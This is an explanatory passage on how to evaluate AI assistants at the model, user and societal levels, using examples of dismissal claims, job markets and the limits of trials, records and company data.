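In 2024, Gabriel and colleagues divided tests of AI into three layers: the model, the people using it, and the wider system. For an assistant that helps with lawsuits, the first layer would cover whether the laws it cites exist. The second would cover whether people using it write better complaints than people working alone. The third would cover what happens to courts, opponents and other litigants when thousands of people use it.

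Testers can measure different aspects of a single concern. For misinformation, they could count a model's false statements, count the users who believe them, or track how false beliefs spread through a population. Gabriel and colleagues gave developers the main responsibility for testing models, and product companies the main responsibility for studying users. They thought public bodies were best placed to study effects on society because these bodies have expertise that developers lack, for example in finance. They called missing or overly narrow tests "evaluation gaps" and warned that people are less likely to remedy a harm that nobody measures.

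An ordinary randomized trial can't fill the gap at the third layer, because an assistant also affects the people in the comparison group. Suppose 100 people apply for ten jobs and a researcher gives 50 of them an assistant. If they get seven of the jobs and the other 50 get three, the trial will show assistants more than doubling an applicant's chances, from 6 to 14 percent. But if all 100 have assistants, there are still only ten jobs, so the average chance is 10 percent, the same as before anyone had one. To detect this, a researcher would have to give assistants to everyone in some towns and nobody in others, then compare the towns.

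Researchers have studied these effects without controlling who has AI. The court studies used public records, which cover every case but can't separate the effects of AI from those of other changes in the same years. Galdin and Silbert isolated one effect with a simulation, which required stronger assumptions. Simulations like the one by Willis and colleagues let developers inspect assistants' strategies and reject harmful ones before release, though they aren't forecasts.

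AI companies can see what people ask their assistants to do, but none of these researchers could. Cohen-Sasson had to infer AI use from writing style, and checked the measure against estimates of ChatGPT's weekly users. The two were almost perfectly correlated over 11 quarters, but many other things that grew steadily in those years would also have correlated with ChatGPT's user numbers.

The companies can't see how their assistants affect other people and institutions. OpenAI may know that someone drafted a dismissal claim, but not how long a judge spent on it, what the employer paid to answer it or whose hearing was delayed by a month. It also can't see what people ask rival assistants, and it chooses which of its figures to publish. Even with Freelancer.com's full database, Galdin and Silbert couldn't tell who had used ChatGPT outside the site, and their agreement with the company barred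 them from publishing its actual hiring rates.

It would help if AI companies published weekly counts of Australian conversations about dismissal claims, without revealing anyone's messages, and the Fair Work Commission compared them with the applications it receives. That would still not show which applicants had used AI. In his *President's statement*, Hatcher (2026) published draft guidance that would require people to state in each document whether they had used generative AI to prepare it. If most of them answered honestly, the Commission could compare outcomes and staff time for applications prepared with and without AI, and find out whether AI use leads to weaker claims or only more of them.
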